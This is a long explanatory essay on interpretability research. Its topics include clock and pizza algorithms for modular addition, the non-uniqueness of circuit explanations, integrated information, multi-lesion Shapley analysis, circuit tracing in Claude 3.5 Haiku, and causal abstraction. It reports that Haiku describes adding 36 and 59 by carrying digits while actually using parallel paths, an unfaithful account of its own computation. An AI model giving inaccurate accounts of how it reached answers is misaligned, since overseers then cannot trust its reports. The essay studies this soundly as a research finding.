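Researchers can't look inside the people in these experiments to check which procedure they used, but in a trained artificial network they can read every weight, record every unit on every possible input, change any part and run the network again. Such networks should therefore be the easiest place to see whether behaviour can reveal a mechanism, or whether full access to the insides can settle the question when behaviour doesn't.

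### Adding on a clock face

One of the most studied cases is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$, which is usually a prime such as 59. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network eventually got all the other pairs right, so it had not just memorised answers.

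The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has an attention step, which can in effect multiply one input by another, followed by a layer of ordinary units. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method the clock algorithm:

1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. The number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 360° \times ka/p$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
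2. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$ and picks the highest.

For 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, the angles are 300° and 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where the 1 is. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 each get 0.87.

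With 59 numbers the neighbours are much closer together, so the networks use several circles with different frequencies and add up the scores. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. An answer that is wrong by one scores 0.95 on the circle with frequency 3, −0.24 on the one with 17 and −0.03 on the one with 44, which adds up to about 0.69. The right answer scores 1 on each circle, or 3 in total.

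### The same sums by another method

Zhong and colleagues also trained a nearly identical network whose attention they held constant, so that it could not multiply its inputs. It still learned the task, but by taking the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles.

For 10 + 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. For 6 + 7, which also makes 1, it lies in the opposite direction, 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the line through the centre that joins these two directions, and each of the other answers has its own line. The lines divide the circle into pairs of opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm. The network then doubles the direction, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. The doubling needs only something like an absolute value, which is easy to build from units that output zero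 whenever their total is negative.

The score for each answer is now

$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't affect which answer scores highest unless it is zero, but it does affect the margin. The table shows the scores on an ordinary clock face.

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
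|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers in the last row are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8, which add up to 10, is also the centre, so a midpoint there doesn't determine the answer. When $p$ is prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

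A record of right and wrong answers can't distinguish a good clock network from a good pizza network. Zhong and colleagues used three kinds of further evidence, each of which requires more access than the one before:

- **Scores.** In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation in the scores and 1 means that it explains none, this network came out at 0.17 and the other at 0.85.
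- **Small changes to the inputs.** An algorithm that starts by adding its inputs should respond in the same way to a nudge to either one. An algorithm that multiplies them should not, because the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the two responses was 99 per cent in the pizza network and 33 per cent in the clock network.
- **Removing circles.** With only one circle left, the pizza network got 33 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. With three circles, the pizza network got 91 per cent right and the clock network 100 per cent.

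The pizza network contained three more circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the main three lay close together. A network with only these extra circles got 17 per cent of sums right, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles were left over from an early stage of training, although they look like a remedy for the algorithm's weakness. A neuroscientist who found such a neat pattern in a brain might well assume that the animal used it.

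*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through that layer and checking the outputs. They knew that the layer doubled the direction but not how, so this step remained less well understood than the rest.

### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design can lead it to a qualitatively different algorithm. Two later papers dispute this.

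McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number in both sets. In their account of the networks, each circle picks out the numbers that lie near the right answer on that circle, and only the right answer is near on all of them. This works even when $p$ is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

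It also needs few circles. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer modulo 59 outscores every other by a tenth of its own score. With 5,900 numbers, eight frequencies are enough. In clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention, they found that the total input to a unit in the first layer was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Replacing the units with such waves did not reduce accuracy. On this account, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm, just as two programs can use the same search strategy but store their data differently.

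Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks don't use the clock algorithm at all. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the units that share a frequency just after the attention step. In both networks, the activity of these units formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm requires, with more than 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. The clock network's activity would have formed a circle if it had already added the angles. Hundreds of newly trained networks also produced discs. The exception was a design that receives its two inputs side by side. Its activity formed the surface of a doughnut, of which the disc is a flattened version.

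The question isn't settled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from October 2026, still says that the standard network learns the clock algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that plain networks can have a qualitatively different pattern of weights. Although the two published networks share the disc, Zhong and colleagues found that they responded differently to losing circles. The networks can have the same geometry in one layer and still differ in how they turn it into scores. Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to cover, and more data about the networks won't decide that.

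Sometimes two networks seem to work differently only because of how researchers describe them. Networks trained on modular *multiplication* seemed to use every frequency at once, without the sparse structure found for addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that the structure appears if you write each number as a power of one fixed number and relabel it by its exponent. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth. To multiply 2 by 4, you can add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6. The sixth power of 3 is 1, which is also the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The multiplication networks also add on a circle, but the numbers are arranged on it in the order of the powers.

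These differences have few consequences in modular addition, because there are only $p^2$ possible sums and a good network gets them all right. They matter more on inputs unlike the training data, where networks that fit that data equally well can behave differently depending on which algorithm they learned (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Larger models may also use a different method. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by adding in base 10 and then converting the result to the right cycle.

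### Counting every explanation

For modular addition, researchers proposed an algorithm and checked it, but they could not check every alternative. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

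There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and accept either. Méloux and colleagues applied the two strategies researchers normally follow to find out which method their network used.

The first strategy is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still performs the task when the rest is removed. This search yielded 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Interpreting each unit in a circuit as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

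The same unit can have more than one reading, depending on which outputs count as "on". Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. It is an OR gate if any output above 0.5 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

The other strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for the units that carry it out. To test a candidate set of units, researchers run the network on one input, replace those units' activity with their activity on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 XOR formulas they knew would fit into the network. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

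The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, 3,209 circuits passed the test in the last few layers alone.

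The counts are alarming, but the network's workings are still known. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could calculate exactly what each unit does to the next. They couldn't find a unique simplified description. The imaginary unit above is an adder, and calling it OR or AND discards part of what it does. Stricter rules might therefore remove many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. The researchers also accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network. It does matter to anyone who claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour in an animal, because more than one circuit can be enough to produce the behaviour.

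A variation on XOR shows how researchers can sometimes do better. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) describes a task, devised by Devon Jarvis and colleagues, with a third input that also signals the answer. If this signal is strong, the network relies on it and needs only two hidden neurons. The network solves XOR properly if the signal is weak, using a separate hidden neuron for each of the four combinations of inputs. Researchers can easily tell from the neurons' responses which method the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell show that a pressure to keep activity and connections small, which brains also face, can account for the choice. The neurons are informative here because this pressure rules out most of the wasteful ways to do the task, and because the researchers already knew which two methods to look for.

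### A loop and a chain that behave alike

All these networks took whatever form training happened to give them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues built a pair of networks by hand, which let them calculate exactly what any experiment on the pair would show.

Each network has four units that are either on or off and all update together. In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule with reliabilities of 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent. The other network is a chain without feedback. Its first unit has no input and turns on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 69.7 per cent. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 again in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain.

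In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 = 0.578$$

The recurrent network is adding modulo 2. If its units start in the states $x_1$ to $x_4$, then after one step unit 2 holds $x_1 + x_3 + x_4$, unit 3 holds $x_1 + x_2 + x_4$ and unit 4 holds $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. Unit 1 then adds these up:

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + 2x_4 = x_1 \pmod 2$$

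Even multiples disappear, so without mistakes the output would equal the input, whatever the other units were doing. With mistakes, it matches if an even number of the four updates go wrong. The probability of that is

$$\frac{1 + 0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70}{2} = 0.578$$

where each factor is twice a unit's reliability minus 1. The two networks therefore have the same input-output law from all 16 starting states, and an experimenter could repeat the test a million times without learning which one was in the box.

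### Integrated information

He and colleagues compared the networks' integrated information, written $\varphi$. A system's present state constrains what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. Integrated information measures how much of this constraint would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The least damaging cut is the one with the smallest loss per severed connection, and $\varphi$ is that cut's whole loss, up to a limit. In the chain, nothing feeds into the first unit, so cutting the connections into it changes nothing and $\varphi$ is 0. Every way of cutting the recurrent network causes some loss, and its $\varphi$ is 0.28 bits. The largest possible value for four units is 1.21 bits.

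Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. If the theory is right, the recurrent network has a trace of consciousness and the chain has none, although they behave alike. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into a general objection called the unfolding argument. Any network with feedback can be unfolded into one without it by copying all the units for every time step. The four units above, followed for two steps, become three layers of four. Doerig and colleagues prove that the unfolded network gives the same output at the chosen delay and that its $\varphi$ is always 0. So no behavioural test at that delay can support a theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, because the result would be the same without that structure.

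He and colleagues accept this, but reply that the two networks can still be told apart. Their behaviour matches only at a delay of two steps. The probabilities of the outputs can differ by as much as 0.48 after one step and 0.07 after three. Recordings from inside the networks distinguish them better. After one step, unit 2 of the recurrent network depends on three other units, while unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1. An experimenter recording a single interior unit would expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network in about 17 trials, or in about four trials if recording all four units.

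This answers the claim that experiments can't reveal causal structure. It doesn't help much with consciousness itself, because an experimenter who has established that one network has the higher $\varphi$ still needs independent evidence of which is conscious. That evidence is usually behaviour, such as what people report.

### What an experiment can establish

The number of trials follows from the odds formula used earlier. Each trial multiplies the odds between two mechanisms by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the result. Let $D$ be the average logarithm of this ratio, when the experimenter compares the true mechanism with the hardest one to tell apart for which the claim would be false. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who accepts a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong needs, on average, at least

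$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the top of the fraction is about 3, so a claim with $D = 0.1$ needs at least 30 trials and one with $D = 0.01$ at least 300. If $D = 0$, because some rival mechanism would give exactly the same results in that experiment, no number of trials is enough.

Recording from *some* of the units can leave $D$ at zero. Suppose an experimenter records three of the four units for one step after setting their states. The fourth unit's reliability affects $\varphi$ but not the recordings, so networks whose $\varphi$ differs by up to 1.13 bits would produce identical data. A valid 95 per cent interval for $\varphi$ would have to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, which is most of the possible range. Recording a later step can solve this problem, because by then the hidden unit has influenced the others.

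In a network of five such units, recording from three of them, for however long, cannot reveal the individual reliabilities of the two hidden units. The recordings depend on the hidden pair only through the product of their fidelities, where fidelity is twice the reliability minus 1. Hidden units with reliabilities of 90 and 70 per cent have fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4, whose product is 0.32. Reliabilities of 82 and 75 per cent give fidelities of 0.64 and 0.5, which have the same product, so the recordings can't distinguish the two networks. Setting one of the hidden units directly does distinguish them. Neuroscientists nearly always record from a small fraction of the neurons involved, so they have reason to worry about this kind of ambiguity, though nobody knows how common it is in brains.

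Part of the difficulty is that $\varphi$ itself can change sharply when the network barely changes. If all four units of the recurrent network are equally reliable, at 82.2 per cent, $\varphi$ is 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes less reliable by even the smallest amount, $\varphi$ drops to 0.33 bits, because a different cut now has the smallest loss per connection. A model can therefore predict a network's activity almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong $\varphi$. A critic of the theory might reasonably see this as a reason to doubt that $\varphi$ measures anything as important as consciousness.

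He and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in networks not designed to be confusing. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to keep track of whether they had seen an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find the hidden units that carried the running answer, they replaced the activity of some units with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. For it to do so more than 90 per cent of the time, ten networks needed two units replaced, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Like the stomach circuits of healthy crabs, the networks performed equally well with different insides. The counts somewhat exaggerate the differences, because a network whose best pair of units worked 89 per cent of the time would be counted as needing more than two.

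### Breaking one part at a time

Interventions resolved several of these cases, but researchers can also misread the results of an intervention. For example, some transistors in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor seemed to belong to a single video game. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, note that Jonas and Kording called their results "grossly misleading", even though they had disabled each transistor in the chip.

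A transistor that helps subtract numbers would look specific to one game if only that game subtracted while starting. Lesioning every transistor doesn't correct this mistake, because each lesion shows only whether the games still start without that transistor.

A chip is not a very fair substitute for a brain, because engineers build chips with little redundancy. Breaking one part often stops the whole chip, while brains can lose many neurons and keep working. Single lesions can also mislead in systems that tolerate damage, because the system may keep working without a part that normally contributes a great deal. Fakhar and Hilgetag demonstrated this with a very small network, which has just one hidden neuron according to The Transmitter. An evolutionary algorithm had designed it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for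 a person.

They first silenced each neuron in turn, and silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference. They then cut each connection in turn. The most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, and its effect was disastrous, even though silencing the neuron had removed this same connection along with ten others. The network's weights were fixed, so it could not have adapted to the damage. This is a demonstration with one network, not a mathematical proof, but it is enough to show that silencing every part in turn can give the wrong ranking of the parts' importance.

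Their remedy is to silence parts in many combinations. It uses the Shapley value, which economists devised to share out fairly what a group has earned together. Imagine switching the parts on one at a time in some order and noting how much the score changes when part $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

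Here $n$ is the number of parts, $S$ is the set of parts switched on before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score with only those parts working. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact network.

A hypothetical network with three neurons shows why this helps. Neuron A plays the game and earns 100 points. Neuron B disrupts A and reduces the score to zero unless neuron C inhibits B.

| Neuron | Points lost when only this neuron is silenced | Shapley value |
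|---|---|---|
| A, which plays | 100 | 83 |
| B, which disrupts A | 0 | −17 |
| C, which inhibits B | 100 | 33 |

C is needed only because of B, so silencing both leaves the score at 100. Single lesions don't reveal this, because they make A and C appear equally important and B appear to do nothing. Neurologists know of similar cases, in which a second brain injury partly restores an ability lost to the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few such pairs in their network.

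By this method, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, and most of its value came from its connection to itself. One of the input neurons had a negative value, almost entirely because of its connection to neuron 0. Silencing neuron 0 had seemed harmless, perhaps because it removed both something useful and the route by which another neuron did harm. Single lesions had missed the harmful neuron and made two others look harmful.

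The number of combinations doubles with every extra part and passes a million at 20 parts, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders. The Transmitter reports that the researchers have since applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters. Kording co-authored a later paper on the approach, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025). The method would be much harder to use on an animal, because experimenters would need to silence hundreds of different combinations of neurons and let the animal recover each time.

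A Shapley value is also an average over networks that are mostly broken, and it doesn't show what a part does. In the table, 33 points is a fair share for neuron C, but the number doesn't reveal that C works by inhibiting B. Finding that out requires looking at the connections and the activity, as Fakhar and Hilgetag went on to do. A multi-lesion study of Jonas and Kording's chip would likewise divide the credit for starting a game among thousands of transistors without showing that some of them subtract.

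## Language models and simplified copies of them

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers can read and change all its weights, as they can in a small network that adds on a clock face, but a large model has billions, too many to make sense of one by one. Looking at single units doesn't help much either, since one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore often study a simpler stand-in, trained to reproduce the model's internal signals. This raises the same question as the robot cricket did, whether the stand-in gets its answers in the same way as the original.

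### Tracing a circuit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a widely used method of this kind in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger ones. Language models have the same attention steps and ordinary units as the small transformers that learned modular addition, but in many layers. The method keeps the attention steps, which move information between words, and replaces the ordinary units.

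1. The researchers train millions of new units, called features, to reproduce what the ordinary units output. Each feature reads the signals at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A penalty on activity keeps nearly all of them silent at any given word. In the largest stand-in for the small model, about 88 of 10 million features are active at a time.
2. They put the features in place of the ordinary units. This gives a replacement model, which can run on its own.
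3. To study one prompt, they copy the attention pattern from the original and add a correction wherever the features' output is wrong.
4. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next words. The strength of an arrow between two features is the activity of the first times the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
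5. They prune about nine in ten of the nodes, which costs roughly a fifth of the behaviour explained, and group similar features by hand.
6. They test the graph on the original model, by suppressing a group of features there and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have replicated and extended this work.

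### How closely the stand-in matches

Without the corrections, the largest stand-in for the small model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the score on ordinary text would probably be higher. A review from November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives a figure of about 50 per cent. Stand-ins can do much better on a narrow range of text. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one matched a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 98.7 per cent of tokens in prompts from the tasks under study.

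The corrections guarantee an exact match because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts it, they absorb whatever the features fail to capture. If the original layer outputs 7, the correction adds 2 when the features supply 5, and 7 when they supply nothing. A more useful measure is how much of the output the graph traces back to the prompt. In one example from the small model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from corrections, which nobody can interpret.

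### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest example in *Circuit Tracing* is Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph splits into parallel paths. One approximates the answer, with features that include one for sums near 92. Another computes only the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activate features for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths produce 95.

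The features for "6 and 9" resemble an entry in an addition table, and some algebra shows why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose a feature receives separate signals about two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and fires when its total input $f(a,b)$ is positive. Because $f$ is one function of $a$ plus another of $b$,

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then also be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect all the pairs that sum to 5, and only those pairs, in a single step.

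Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in Haiku. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9, and left the path for the rough size mostly unaffected. But 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is, so other signals about size must also contribute. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given a number ending in 2. The graph therefore correctly separates the paths, but it doesn't predict every answer.

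Anthropic's companion study in the Transformer Circuits Thread found one of the "6 and 9" features active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" features with a "9 and 9" feature, the model predicted 1998.

They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Haiku's reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. The reply matches how people usually describe addition. Haiku learned to produce such descriptions from text but learned to add by a separate process, so its description is weak evidence of how it adds.

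### Limits of the graphs

The interventions give only coarse support for the addition circuit. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect, and checked whether the results went in the right direction. In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also made the same small changes to the original and to the corrected stand-in, which matches the original's activity exactly on a given prompt. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer.

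The method can also miss the most interesting step. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku answers "B", the letter beside 1945. The graph traces this to a feature that marks B as the correct answer, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depends on where the model's attention goes, which the method copies without explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention.

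### The right output by another route

Chris Olah, one of the circuit-tracing researchers, built a toy example of a stand-in that matches its original but works differently. The original in Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two units per number:

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

A stand-in trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, three 1s followed by zeros, 5 per cent of the training data. The stand-in also learned a feature that fires for that list and outputs all three 1s at once. The original handles this list like any other. The stand-in learned the shortcut because its training penalises activity, and the shortcut uses one active feature where the original method needs three.

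A simplified version with three numbers shows the difference. The shortcut feature has activity $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which it sends to all three outputs.

| Input | Original's output | Shortcut's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The original and the shortcut give the same outputs for the repeated list, but changing the first number affects only the first output in the original and all three in the shortcut. In the trained stand-in, other features help with other inputs. Olah therefore tried penalising the stand-in for responding differently from the original to small changes in the input. This removed the shortcut but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in a real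 model, whose units each represent several things.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the features used in circuit tracing can take a different kind of shortcut. It describes a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The stand-in reproduced the output of both layers, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its first-layer features had learned the few combinations that give "true" and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph of the stand-in would show one step where the network takes two.

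The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* makes such a shortcut attractive. For each feature it is proportional to

$$\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\,a)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activity, $c$ is a constant, and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the combined size of its output weights at all layers. Suppose a feature that writes to one layer has $c\,\lVert W \rVert\,a = 1$, and so costs 0.76. If it writes equally strongly to a second layer, $\lVert W \rVert$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and the cost rises only to 0.89. Using a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 1.52. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk themselves. In one of their examples, features for Copenhagen and for Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the stand-in collapsed the whole exchange into the first layer.

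### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if, over some range of data, the activity it implies at each layer is also close to the model's. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 gives the right output but is not explanatorily faithful.

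Explanatory faithfulness is much harder to achieve, but taken literally, it still allows stand-ins that take shortcuts. Olah's stand-in reproduces the layer's output on the repeated list, and the stand-in that skips a step reproduces the output of both layers. A stand-in with corrections automatically passes on the prompt it was built for. To exclude these cases, researchers need to compare how the explanation and the model respond to interventions.

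### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory of causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. Let $L$ be a network and $H$ a simpler algorithm that might describe it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* requires that

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating its state should give the same result as carrying out the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

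Suppose a network receives two pairs of numbers and has to answer "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. The network might have two units that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the first pair. Both units are zero only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so together they could represent the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches".

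To test this, an experimenter gives the network 3, 3, 5, 8, and it answers "no". The experimenter then runs it on 3, 4, 6, 6 and copies the activity of those two units into the first run. The algorithm now has "not equal" for both pairs, so the network's answer should change to "yes". Méloux and colleagues applied this test, called an interchange intervention, to their small networks. Researchers score an algorithm by how often it correctly predicts the network's answer.

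In a large network, the information about the first pair may be spread over many units. In that case, researchers train a map that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of the new coordinates, and convert the result back. Most use linear maps, in practice rotations, but the theory allows any reversible map.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the theory is far too permissive if it allows any map. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs it. The conditions are that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

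In rough outline, the proof is that if no layer loses information, the activity in a layer identifies the input exactly. A complicated enough map can therefore detect which inputs the experimenter has combined and convert them into activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out nearly all of the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than the last step.

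Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. With linear maps, the variables for equal pairs were much harder to find in the third layer of a trained network than in the first, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps. Flexible maps also reached over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

The result was even more striking with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names to pick one. A flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent from the beginning. A high score therefore can't show that the model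 uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

In practice, the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did not work for every algorithm. One algorithm for comparing pairs copies the first input and does the rest in one step, and its score stayed near 50 per cent even with a flexible map. They suspect that this map was still not flexible enough.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score followed the model's own ability fairly closely during training, which suggests the map was detecting something the model had learned. But this restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies a different restriction, in which each concept must have its own block of coordinates.

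*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can mislead. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The model also has an added unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but this unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still make it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb.

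Here is an example with made-up numbers. The new unit's activity, $g$, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. The signal that controls the verb, $n$, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map uses the coordinates $g + n$ and $n - g$.

| | $g$ | $n$ | $g + n$ | $n - g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| The man's sentence after copying $g + n$ from the woman's | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

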